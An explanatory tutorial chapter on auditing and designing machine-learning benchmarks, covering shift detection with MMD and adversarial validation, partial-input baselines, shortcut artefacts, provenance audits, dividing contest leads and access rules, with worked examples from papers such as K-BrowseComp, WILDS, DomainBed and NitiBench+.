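Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no classifier. It uses a similarity measure, called a kernel, that gives every pair of items a number, usually between 0 and 1. The squared MMD is

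(mean similarity within training data) + (mean similarity within test data) − 2 × (mean similarity between the two).

Suppose these means are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.49. The squared MMD is then 0.50 + 0.52 − 0.98 = 0.04. If the parts came from the same distribution, all three means would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

Such tests lose power when each item is represented by many numbers, as texts usually are. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) therefore compares a trained model's predictions instead of its inputs. If a classifier labels 25% of validation articles as opinion pieces but 13% of test articles, a simple statistical test comparing the two percentages can detect the change.

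### A worked case: K-BrowseComp

*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to a benchmark of 400 questions for AI agents that search the Korean web. People wrote 300 of the questions (the "verified" part), and an AI agent wrote the other 100 (the "synthetic" part). The two parts aren't training and test data, but the method works for any two parts of a dataset.

| Information the classifier received | AUC |
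| --- | --- |
| Question text, as a vector | 0.887 |
| Length, category and question type | 0.828 |
| Length only | 0.789 |
| Category only | 0.777 |
| Question type only | 0.425 |

The simple features explain much of the difference. Synthetic questions average 248 characters and verified ones 174. Entertainment and media make up 36% of the verified part but 9% of the synthetic part, while science, IT and academia make up 7% of the verified part and 33% of the synthetic part. The mix of question types is almost the same in both parts, where 53.3% and 53.0% of questions require following a chain of facts and the rest require combining several conditions.

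An AUC of 0.425 can come from cross-validation on a useless feature, so it isn't necessarily evidence of a reversed signal. If the synthetic items in the held-out fold happen to include more chain questions than average, those in the remaining folds include fewer, so the classifier learns the opposite of the held-out fold's pattern.

The squared MMD was 0.032, with a p-value of 0.004975. That is 1/201, the lowest p-value that 200 shuffles can give, which results if none of them matched the real value. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the p-value doesn't measure how large it is.

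Showing that two parts are alike takes more data than people might expect. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) tested pools of texts that should differ only in whether a model had trained on them. A classifier given only the text had an AUC of about 0.95 when the pools came from different corpora and 0.48 to 0.54 when they came from the same one. The paper's stricter check requires the whole confidence interval for the AUC to lie between 0.45 and 0.55. With 200 texts in each pool, the 95% interval extends about 0.057 either side, so even an AUC of exactly 0.5 would fail. It would need about 260 texts per pool to pass.

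K-BrowseComp also shows that two separable parts of a benchmark can still rank models similarly. Nine models have scores on both parts, and the two rankings differ by only three swaps between adjacent models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.83. The models in each swap were at most three points apart on the verified part. Knowing that synthetic questions were longer would help an entrant only if length also helped to predict the answers.

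The classifier also can't detect differences that don't show in the text. Lee and colleagues kept a synthetic question only if two particular models had failed to answer it. Korean speakers given 30 minutes per question solved 1 of 30 verified questions and 8 of 30 synthetic ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the same verified questions and 11 of the synthetic ones. So the synthetic questions were harder than the verified ones for the model but apparently easier for people.

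### False alarms from harmless shift

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how often such tests raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. They used models that classify table rows and 14 datasets with a known shift. They set each detection method to raise an alarm on about 5% of batches without a shift. The shift was benign on seven of the datasets, meaning that accuracy changed by less than 4.8 points.

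A detector based on MMD raised an alarm on almost every batch for five of those seven datasets. One was an income dataset, on which the model's accuracy rose 9.4 points after the shift. A detector that compared the model's predictions did better, raising no alarm on 40–76% of batches for five of the seven.

The reason is simple if the shift changes only the inputs. Let M be the set of inputs the model gets wrong. Its error rate is the probability that an input falls in M, so a shift changes the error rate by

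P_test(M) − P_train(M).

Suppose a classifier makes all its mistakes on satirical articles. If the test set has twice as much sport as the training data but the same share of satire, adversarial validation will give a high AUC even though the error rate is the same. Without labels, a test cannot locate the articles the classifier gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor based only on features can track harm perfectly. Their own detector flagged over 90% of batches for two of the benign datasets.

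*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on whether it is a covariate or label shift. Even a harmful shift may leave a leaderboard's order largely unchanged, as the new ImageNet images did.

### Baselines that see only part of the input

Adversarial validation also misses any artefact that is equally common in the training and test sets. A random split of ISOT should give an AUC near 0.5, even though the subject field alone is enough to predict every label. A partial-input baseline can find such artefacts because it uses the real labels. The researcher keeps only part of the input in every training and test item, then trains and tests a new model. If that part shouldn't be enough to do the task, a good score means the model is using a shortcut.

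The best-known examples come from natural language inference, where a system decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers received a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each of these three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes the habits in their writing. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one contradiction says that she is "not" taking money for them, and the neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, that she is helping to provide for her family. Someone who knows these habits can often guess the label without reading the premise.

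Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a model that received only the hypotheses on ten datasets. On SNLI, it was right 69.0% of the time, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one of them, its accuracy of 86.6% was higher than the best published result for systems that used both the premise and the hypothesis (80.6%).

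A hypothesis-only model's score should be compared with the share of items that have the most common label, not with zero or with an equal chance for each label. A high score isn't worrying in itself. On another dataset, the model scored 85.3% only because 85.3% of the items had the same label and it always predicted that label.

Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers were also accurate on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses worked much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses seem to share some patterns.

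A test for an exploitable split may need only a very small part of the input. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tried rules based only on a step's position, using 14 splits from five benchmarks in which a system reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. On τ-bench, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the label is a convention that usually marks the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is nearly always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, position rules did little better than chance.

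### What a low score can hide

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can pass a partial-input test and still be easy to exploit. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the pair identified the label. A model given both sentences could score 100% without understanding them, even though a model given only one could do no better than chance.

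They also found a natural example in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6% and solved 15% of the items that the first model had got wrong. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and people in photos tend to smile at the camera, so the model could learn that "camera" in the premise and a crying boy in the hypothesis mean a contradiction.

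Weak signals spread over many features are hard to find by inspection. *Competency Problems* (2021) offers a statistical test for single features. If a word occurs in 300 hypotheses and the three labels are equally common, each label should apply to about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 8. The word would be suspicious if 130 of them were labeled as contradictions.

Suppose that each of 400 words occurs in 52% of the texts in one class and 48% in the other, independently of the others. With 1,000 texts per class, a difference of this size typically isn't statistically significant. Each word alone has an AUC of 0.52, yet a classifier that uses all 400 could reach 0.87. Deleting the most suspicious words would leave most of the signal, which is probably why Verma's classifiers still worked on ISOT after losing 1,000 words. Auditors should therefore train a model on all the remaining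 features as well as testing each one separately.

### Training on the test set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set, so you can't train a partial-input baseline on them. The usual alternative for questions about images is a blind test, which gives an existing model the question without the image. This test measures what the model can already guess, but not what an entrant could learn from the benchmark's own patterns.

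Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers look for those patterns before releasing a benchmark. They apply five-fold cross-validation to the test set itself, training a text-only language model on the questions and answers in four folds and scoring it on the fifth. They then subtract the model's score from before this training to remove the effect of its prior knowledge.

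| Benchmark | Before training | After training on other folds | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (questions about images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (questions that need expert knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

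VSI-Bench and CV-Bench contain questions generated from templates, which leave strong patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Of the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, 64 mention books, and books are the answer to 60 of those.

A blind test alone would have missed some of this. The untrained model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without the images, probably from general knowledge, since training on the other folds added almost nothing.

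Brown and colleagues set no threshold for a worrying gain. MMStar offers a rough one, since it still shows a gain of about 5 points even though its designers filtered out questions that models could answer without the image. On CV-Bench, a rerun or a different scoring rule can move the gain by several points. A gain of 5 points is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, while 13 or 18 points should make a designer revise the questions. A small gain is only a lower limit on what models can gain from shortcuts, because a stronger model might learn more, and the method can't find shortcuts in the images.

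How questions are divided into folds also matters, because several questions can concern the same room. Keeping each room's questions in the same fold lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0, so most of the gain came from patterns that hold across rooms.

There is also evidence that ordinary training exploits these patterns. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about different rooms, then fine-tuned a video model on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. An entrant could train this way in good faith, without access to the test set, and still get nearly all of its gain from shortcuts.

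### Tracing the data to its source

Some faults are undetectable with any of these classifiers. If the same people appear in the training and test data, the two parts look more alike, so adversarial validation gives a more reassuring AUC. Finding such faults requires a provenance audit, which checks where the data came from, who defined the labels and how the split was made.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) audited the UCR archive, the standard collection for classifying time series such as heartbeats or electricity use. For each of its 128 datasets, the researchers recorded the source publication, the original task, the kind of series, the origin of the labels, the origin of the split and any leakage. They marked each finding as based on a passage in a source, a property of the data files or an inference. AI agents drafted and checked the records, and the researchers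 settled disputed cases.

| Verdict on the split | Datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Concern: shared people, devices or other sources, or exact duplicates | 41 |
| Unclear: too little information to check | 65 |
| Separated | 7 |
| Different periods of the same process | 7 |
| Generated by a program, so not checked this way | 8 |

The first two rows add up to 106 datasets, or 83% of the archive. For 65 of them, nobody can tell from the available records whether the split is faulty. The other 41 raise concerns that differ in severity. In 17 datasets, at least one test series also occurs in the training data, but in nine of those the duplicates make up less than 1% of the test set.

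A large share of duplicates doesn't necessarily raise the score much. In the dataset PowerCons, 37% of the test series are duplicates. MiniRocket, a standard classifier, got all of those right and 99.1% of the others, so the duplicates raised its score by only about 0.3 points. In Crop, 16% are duplicates, and MiniRocket's accuracy was 99.2% on them and 72.2% on the rest. The duplicates therefore raised its overall accuracy by 4.4 points, to about 76.6%, though some of that difference may be because the duplicated series were easier anyway.

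The audit also found 52 datasets whose task doesn't match a real prediction problem. For example, one experiment recorded airway pressure in pigs to test whether it could reveal internal bleeding, but the archive uses the recordings for identifying which of 52 pigs produced each one. Even with a clean split, a score on that task doesn't measure how well a model detects bleeding.

### Auditing an entry

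Even if a split is exploitable, a particular entry may not have exploited it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows how to check this for models that read the logs of failed AI agents and name the faulty step. The benchmark's builders had inserted an error at one step in each of 311 logs from an agent called ALFAgent, and the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at that step, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

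Xu and Gao fine-tuned four models on these labels, and the models scored 99.7–100%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 without this training. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, which moved the cue but not the correct answer. The fine-tuned models lost 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and another model without fine-tuning lost at most 9. Before fine-tuning, one of the four models had lost only 4.5 points from the same added text, so the text itself explains little of the loss.

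An auditor who checked only whether answers followed the cue would have missed this, because at most 8.4% of each fine-tuned model's answers moved to the new last step. The other answers that became wrong moved to other steps that came after the error. An auditor therefore has to measure accuracy too.

An auditor who can't alter the items can check how an entry does on the ones a shortcut fails to solve. On another benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read only the words of the current step were each right on 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of those were the same. GPT-4.1 was right on 57% of the failures that the word classifier missed, so its score can't be due to that shortcut alone.

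### Comparing topics

The easiest way to check a contest entry is to look at its score on each topic. If its lead comes almost entirely from topics missing from the training data, it may have a step that favours those topics, though it may also just be better at unfamiliar material. This check is unreliable for topics with few questions. K-BrowseComp has only four verified questions on economics and public policy, so each is worth 25 percentage points of that topic's score.

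Per-topic scores also let an auditor recalculate the ranking for other mixes of topics. AFTraj contains failures that its builders inserted and failures that occurred naturally. The top system leads the runner-up by 13.9 points on inserted failures and trails by 23.6 on natural ones, so it comes first only if more than 63.0% of the failures are inserted. The actual share is 66.3%, but the builders could easily have chosen a mix that cost the system first place.

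Re-weighting can also show how much of a change in score is due to topics. GPT-5.5 scored 45.7% on the verified part of K-BrowseComp and 26.0% on the synthetic part. On verified questions, it scored 51.4% on entertainment, 25.0% on science and about 44.4% on everything else. With the synthetic part's mix of topics, its verified score would have been

0.09 × 51.4 + 0.33 × 25.0 + 0.58 × 44.4 = 38.7%.

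The change of topics thus explains about 7 of the 20 points, and the rest must come from harder questions within the topics or from chance. The estimate is rough because the science score is based on 20 questions. If the mix of classes also changes, the auditor should correct for that, as Verma did with prior-matched resampling.

To find out how an entry would do on topics that the test set lacks, the auditor needs new items, preferably on topics chosen after the entry was final, because re-weighting can't show this. RAVEN's shortcut test, a related check, compares scores on test sets with more and less overlap between topics.

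### Dividing a three-point lead

If an entry has a step that uses information about the test set, such as the Eedi multipliers, the auditor can run the entry without that step. The auditor should also add the same step to a baseline. Otherwise, the entry gets credit for a trick that anyone could have used.

Suppose an entry scores 78.0% and the baseline 75.0%. The entry multiplies its scores for unseen labels by a constant that its developer chose using the public leaderboard. The auditor tests both systems with and without a multiplier, choosing each system's constant the same way.

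| System | Without multiplier | With multiplier | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | 76.2% | 78.0% | 1.8 |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 77.0% | 2.0 |
| Entry's lead | 1.2 | 1.0 | |

The entry leads by 1.2 points if neither system uses the multiplier and by 1.0 if both do, so about 1.1 points of its original 3-point lead reflect skill and about 1.9 come from the multiplier. The multiplier helped the baseline slightly more than the entry, so the entry gained its advantage because its developer thought of the trick, not because the trick suited the entry unusually well.

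Testing on new data can show whether those 1.9 points are an artefact. Suppose that on fresh topics, with the constants unchanged, the entry scores 71.0% without the multiplier and 70.2% with it, and the baseline scores 69.9% without it. The entry still leads by 1.1 points without the multiplier, but the multiplier now lowers its score by 0.8 points, so the gain was specific to the old test set. If the multiplier had helped about as much on the fresh topics, it would have been a sensible correction for a real shift.

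The test set in this example needs to be large. With 1,000 items, if exactly one of the two systems is right on 20% of them, the standard error of the lead is about 1.4 points, so a lead of 1.1 could easily be chance. The effect of the multiplier is easier to measure, because the entry gives mostly the same answers with and without it. If the multiplier changes whether the entry is right on 5% of the items, the standard error of its gain is 0.7 points, and a gain of 1.8 is probably real. An audit of this size can therefore show that a trick raised the score, but showing that the entry without the trick is better than the baseline would take about 6,500 items.

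Removing a step can also make it seem more important than it is, because the developer tuned the rest of the system to work with it. A fair comparison would retune the entry after removing the step, as the developer would have done without it.

The 1.1 points may still include artefact gain that doesn't come from any separate step, such as gain from relying on publishers' house styles. Testing on fresh topics reveals that kind of gain only if the new articles also come from other publishers.

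## How to build a test set that leaves less to exploit

Auditing an entry can take thousands of extra items, so it is easier to build a test set that leaves less to exploit. The first step is to decide which claim the leaderboard should support. "System A is the best at telling opinion pieces from reports" could mean that it is best on more articles about the subjects in the training data, on subjects that are new to it, or on the mix of articles that one newspaper will give it. Each claim needs its own test data, and a different system may rank first on each.

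### Start from the claim

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) borrows the term "construct validity" from psychological testing. A test has it if it measures what its designers intend it to measure. This depends partly on whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the ability being tested, and the choice of topics directly affects that coverage.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) chose the test domains and the scoring method separately for each of ten datasets. "Domains" is their word for topics, which can be hospitals, cameras or regions. For photographs of wild animals, they tested on cameras that were missing from the training data, because people who monitor wildlife keep installing new ones, and averaged over the test photos. For online comments, the domains are demographic groups that the comments mention. All of the test domains also occur in the training data, and the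 score is the accuracy on the worst one. For satellite images, they combined the two approaches by testing on later years from the same regions and scoring the worst region. One model was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% from Africa. An average dominated by American images would hide the lower figure, which is the one a user in Africa needs.

| Claim | Test data | Main score |
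| --- | --- | --- |
| Works on known topics | new sources or authors, same topics as in training | average, or worst topic if users depend on every topic |
| Works on new topics | several topics that are missing from the training data | equal-weight average over topics |
| Works for a particular user | a random sample of what that user receives, preferably from a later period | average over the sample |

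The rest of the design can follow in this order:

1. Write down the claim, including whether users will retrain the system first.
2. List what items can have in common, such as an author, a source, an event or a template. Put items that share any of these in the same group.
3. Choose a row of the table and assign whole groups or topics to each part of the split.
4. If the claim is about new topics, set aside a validation part with other new topics.
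5. Test the result with partial-input baselines. Adversarial validation is useful too, but a high AUC is no surprise if the topics differ on purpose.
6. Publish the access rules together with the data.

### Grouping items

A split that separates training and test data by one property, such as speaker, can still let them overlap in another, such as the sentences read. *LibriBrain100* (2026), a dataset of brain recordings for decoding speech, uses an older collection in which all the speakers read some of the same sentences. If the split had only separated speakers, those sentences would have appeared in both training and test data. *LibriBrain100* therefore removes the common sentences from the validation and test data, and drops any training speaker who shared other sentences with a test speaker.

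Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) fixed a similar leak in Rotated MNIST, where each domain is a rotation angle. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits to every angle, so a system can be trained on an image at 15 degrees and tested on the same image at 30. They used a different set of images for each angle.

Strict grouping means discarding data. Suppose the 1,000 newspaper articles from the first section are spread evenly over ten newspapers and five subjects. To test on two new newspapers and one new subject at once, the researcher can use only 40 articles for testing and 640 for training. The other 320 come from a test newspaper or cover the test subject, but not both, so the researcher has to leave them out.

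Splitting by group can also leave too few groups in the test set. *KoUniTalk* (2026), a benchmark for animating talking faces, assigns eight of its ten Korean speakers to training, one to validation and one to testing. Its Korean test scores therefore measure performance on only one person, and adding more recordings of that person would not fix this.

### How many topics to hold out

A test set with only one held-out topic can put the wrong system first. PACS is an image benchmark with four domains: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Researchers train on three domains and test on the fourth, holding out each domain in turn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with a published method designed for new domains. Ordinary training was 5.1 points ahead on paintings, 1.0 on photographs and 0.5 on sketches, but 1.4 points behind on cartoons. The published method would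 have ranked first if the benchmark had held out only cartoons.

Rotating the held-out topic takes a lot of compute, and the whole study required training 45,900 networks. Rotation also uses every topic's labels for training at some point, so a contest with secret labels can rotate topics only if the organisers do the training. For a language model that outsiders can't retrain, organisers can only add more test topics.

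Many small topics are better than a few large ones for estimating an average. Spreading 1,000 items over 50 topics instead of 5 cuts the standard error of a lead in half, as calculated in an earlier section. The topics should also differ from one another, which is the aim of HITS sampling. But 20 items give a poor estimate of a system's accuracy on any single topic. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 9 points.

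A worst-topic score is nearly useless when topics are small. A system that is truly 80% accurate on each of 50 small topics will typically score around 60% on its worst one by chance alone. With five topics of 200 items, its worst score would typically be about 77%. Organisers therefore need large topics if they want to report a worst-topic score, and many topics if they want their results to generalise to new ones.

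### Balancing labels and weighting topics

If every topic has the same share of each label, a system can't use the topic to predict the label, as it could in ISOT. Balancing also means discarding data. In the earlier example with 400 politics articles (40% opinion) and 400 sport articles (10% opinion), keeping equal numbers of opinion pieces and reports within each subject leaves 320 politics articles and 80 sport articles, half of the original 800.

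Balancing also makes precision look better than it will be in use. Suppose a system finds 90% of opinion pieces and wrongly flags 10% of reports. Its precision is 90% on balanced data, but only 50% on sport articles in their natural proportions. If organisers report the two rates separately, users can calculate the precision for their own mix of articles.

Weighting topics equally limits how much an entrant can gain from one large topic. If each of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified counted equally, a gain of 10 points on Django would add 0.8 points to the overall score instead of nearly 5. But the overall score would be noisier, because the five smallest projects, which have only about 40 tasks between them, would make up 42% of it.

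Low scores on new topics may only mean that those topics are hard. To check this, Koh and colleagues also trained models on data from the test distribution. They left out a genomics dataset partly because its splits varied so much in difficulty, and they left out datasets on which a shift barely lowered performance, including some splits of Amazon and Yelp reviews. Leaving these out is sensible for a benchmark of methods that deal with shifts, but the benchmark then can't be used to estimate how often shifts lower performance.

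### Standard, random and adversarial splits

Researchers in language processing have disagreed about how to split a corpus when they can't collect new data. Many corpora have a standard split so that results are comparable. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, argued that a ranking on the standard split may not hold on other splits of the same corpus.

They studied part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They got six taggers to run, out of nine that had each reported the best result of their time on the same *Wall Street Journal* articles. On the standard split, they reproduced the published ranking, and every difference was statistically significant. Then they retrained and retested the taggers on 20 random splits.

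Most of the ranking held on the random splits, except for the order of two taggers, LAPOS and Stanford, which had accuracies of 97.22% and 97.35% on the standard split. Stanford was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits and worse on two. On a version of the corpus with more consistent labels, it was worse on 14 of 20. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that the reported improvement was overfitted to the standard split, and recommended testing on many random splits with a correction for multiple comparisons.

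Random splits create an artefact of their own: all the taggers scored slightly higher on them, probably because the data was split sentence by sentence. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and once in the test data. A random split would put some of that article's sentences in the training data and others in the test data.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) objected to random splits because users care about new text, not more sentences from the same corpus. On seven tasks, they compared several kinds of split with new samples, such as articles from another news source or headlines from a later year. One split put the longest 10% of sentences in the test set. Another, the adversarial split, used the nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen sentence as the test set, so that the test data differed as much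 as possible from the rest.

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model made 81% fewer errors than guessing on random splits, 71% fewer on adversarial splits and 45% fewer on new samples. Adversarial splits gave closer estimates than random splits in five tasks. In the other two they underestimated performance, and for predicting emojis they were much further off than random splits.

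The ranking of two versions of a tagger also changed. On random splits, the version with a final layer that makes neighbouring labels consistent scored 0.962, and the version without it scored 0.952. On the new sample, the simpler version was significantly better, at 0.930 against 0.927. Anyone who relied on the twenty random splits to choose a version for that news source would have picked the worse one.

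Both papers are right, but they make different claims. Repeated random splits show whether a lead depends on which sentences ended up in the test set, but not whether it depends on a pattern found throughout the corpus. Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independent test sets or, where those are too expensive, several biased splits.

In contests, deliberately biased splits favour entrants who guess how the test set was made. An entrant who suspects that the test sentences will all be long can join short training sentences together and train on those. Announcing the rule gives everyone the same chance, but all entrants will then prepare for long sentences, and the score will be a weaker measure of how well their systems handle other unexpected differences between training and test data. Averaging over four differently biased splits also helps, because a correct guess about one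 then affects only a quarter of the score.

### When entrants may tune on the new topics

A benchmark with a topic-disjoint split still needs a rule for which data entrants may use to choose their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed in 2020 that the choice of data can change a ranking. They tested nine training algorithms on seven image datasets in a suite called DomainBed. For each algorithm, they tried 20 random settings and picked the best in several ways. One used validation images from the training domains, and another used validation images from the test domain. They call the second method an "oracle" and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

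| Algorithm | Seven-dataset average, tuned on training domains | Seven-dataset average, tuned on test domain | Colored MNIST, tuned on training domains | Colored MNIST, tuned on test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORAL | 67.2 (1st) | 69.1 (joint 3rd) | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| Ordinary training | 67.0 (3rd) | 68.9 (6th) | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 (8th) | 69.2 (2nd) | 51.8 | 70.2 |

IRM, which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every training domain, rose from eighth to second. Nearly all of that rise came from Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label, but differently in each domain. On the other six datasets, IRM was behind ordinary training under both rules, by 1.1 points under one and 1.8 under the other.

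The likely reason is that settings that make IRM ignore colour lower its accuracy on the training domains, so validation on those domains rejects them. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives a similar explanation for why many methods did worse in DomainBed than in their original papers. The stricter rule can therefore hide a method that works. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the stricter rule anyway to avoid leaking information about the test data, but says it may not be the best way to choose a model.

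As a compromise, WILDS provides validation data from domains that occur in neither the training nor the test data, and asks developers to save the test data for the final evaluation. Developers can then tune for unfamiliar domains in general without tuning for the test domains. This requires more domains, which some datasets don't have. The tumour dataset has only five hospitals, with one used for the test, so Koh and colleagues warn that developers could still overfit to that hospital. They also ask for scores on familiar domains, so that readers can tell whether a method copes better with the shift or is better everywhere.

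### Access rules

In a code competition, each team submits a program and the host runs it on the hidden test items without a network connection, so entrants can't study the items. The host still has to remove clues from the files. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* describes several such clues from Kaggle contests. In a contest on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and left the timestamps in place. They had also computed the artificial signals with lower numerical precision than the real background, which left a tiny difference in the averages. In another contest, two of the five subsets were shuffled with the same random seed, so entrants could use the order of one to improve their ranking of the other.

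A program can still read test items that are hidden from people. In the AI-written essay contest, it could read all the test essays before answering. If the host instead gives the program one item at a time, in random order, and clears its memory after each answer, it can't count prompts, build a vocabulary from the test essays or use pseudo-labelling. This also excludes entries that adapt to a batch for good reasons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat learning with unlabelled test inputs as a separate task, called domain adaptation, and organisers who care about both tasks could rank entries separately for each.

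Drawing the public leaderboard's topics and label shares separately from those of the final test would protect better against constants like the Eedi multipliers than serving items one at a time or limiting submissions. There would then be no particular reason to expect a constant fitted to the public scores to suit the final ones. Serving items one at a time would not have stopped the Eedi teams, because they could choose their multipliers in advance. Submission limits and the Ladder make it harder to recover individual labels, but a limit would not have stopped the multipliers either, since the third-placed team needed only two submissions to estimate the share of unseen misconceptions.

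Tight submission limits also frustrate honest entrants. UNICORN, a contest for medical AI models, allowed two validation submissions in total. One entrant complained that this was too few to choose between several versions of a model, and asked for another held-out set with more attempts (cdancette, 2025, *Validation*). A separate validation set on other topics would meet that need without revealing the mix of topics in the test set.

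Rules should also specify what each part of the data is for. OGB is a family of benchmarks on networks. Its *Rules for the Experimental Protocol* allow validation labels for ordinary tuning but not as model input, with one exception. MillionTrees' *Submission guidelines* separate standard entries from non-standard ones. Standard entries may not use extra data and must report results for at least three random seeds.

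Organisers could ask each team to list every constant, filter or word list that depends on the test items, the topic list or leaderboard scores, and to report its score without them. Some teams will leave things out, but organisers who run the submitted code can check the winners.

### AINL-Eval 2025

*AINL-Eval 2025 Shared Task* (Batura, Bruches and colleagues, 2025) applied several of these ideas to detecting machine-written scientific abstracts in Russian. Systems had to decide whether a person or a particular language model had written each abstract. The language models wrote their abstracts from the titles and keywords of real papers, so human and machine abstracts covered the same subjects. The development data included a language model missing from the training data, and teams could submit as often as they liked. For the final test, the organisers added two new subjects, economics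 and biology, and another new language model, DeepSeek-V3. They allowed five attempts, though their results list nine entries for one team.

The best team's accuracy fell from 91.2% in development to 86.4% in the final test, while a simple baseline that weighs words stayed at about 81%. The team's lead over the baseline roughly halved, from 10.4 points to 5.3. The teams that took part in both phases finished in the same order. Batura and colleagues report a single accuracy for each entry, so it isn't clear whether the new subjects or the new language model caused the fall. Reporting scores by subject and by model would have separated the two effects without any extra testing.

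The design also left a large artefact. In the training data, human abstracts averaged 126 words, while the language models' averages ranged from about 50 to 86. Human abstracts also contained ten times as many digits. The prompt had asked the models for a brief summary, which may explain part of the difference in length. DeepSeek-V3 got the same prompt, so a short abstract was probably still a sign of machine text in the final test. The organisers would have had to match the lengths as well as change the topics, because new topics can't remove a clue that comes from how the machine abstracts were generated.

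### NitiBench+

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,670 Thai court cases in 17 areas of law, divided into three parts. The test split has 500 cases, with 29 or 30 from each area, and the authors will never publish it. The public validation split has 498 cases chosen by the same procedure, none of which shares a question with a test case. The remaining 672 cases are a reserve to replace the test split if it leaks.

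The researchers run every model themselves and weight the 17 areas equally. On a scale from 0 to 10, the validation and test scores of 13 models differed by 0.05 points on average and by at most 0.16. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both splits, with a Spearman's rho of at least 0.97. If a new model does much better on the validation split than on the test split, it was probably trained on the published cases.

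Comparing the matched splits can detect memorised validation cases. Like a private leaderboard, though, it can't detect artefact gain, because the same procedure produced both splits. For example, Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 turned the court decisions into questions, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, leads the table. Any advantage this gives Claude Fable 5.1 may be small, because the correct answers are the courts' own words and people checked every case, but the comparison could not reveal it.

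Scores by area usefully supplement the overall ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 leads overall with 7.78, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 7.68, but it comes first in only nine of the 17 areas. Akarajaradwong and colleagues advise readers interested in one area to look at the scores for that area. But each area has only about 30 cases, so some models may come first by chance.

Hidden tests are harder to audit. Outsiders found many of the wrong answers in BIRD because its development set was public. They can't look for wrong answers in NitiBench+'s test split or train a partial-input baseline on it. They can audit the validation split, which was built the same way and so probably has the same faults. NitiBench+'s search tool and collection of laws are not public either, so outsiders can't repeat the test in which models look up the law. AINL-Eval's organisers released the test labels after the contest,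 which allows a full audit but makes the test set less useful for evaluating new models.

### New items for every contest

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* goes further and argues that no published, fixed benchmark can be trusted for language models. Its rule of thumb is to treat test data as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network. By that rule, NitiBench+ counts as leaked from the time its questions were first sent to a commercial model on the developer's servers. The paper proposes contests in which all teams attempt new items at the same time, so that nobody has seen them before. It acknowledges that this makes results harder to reproduce.

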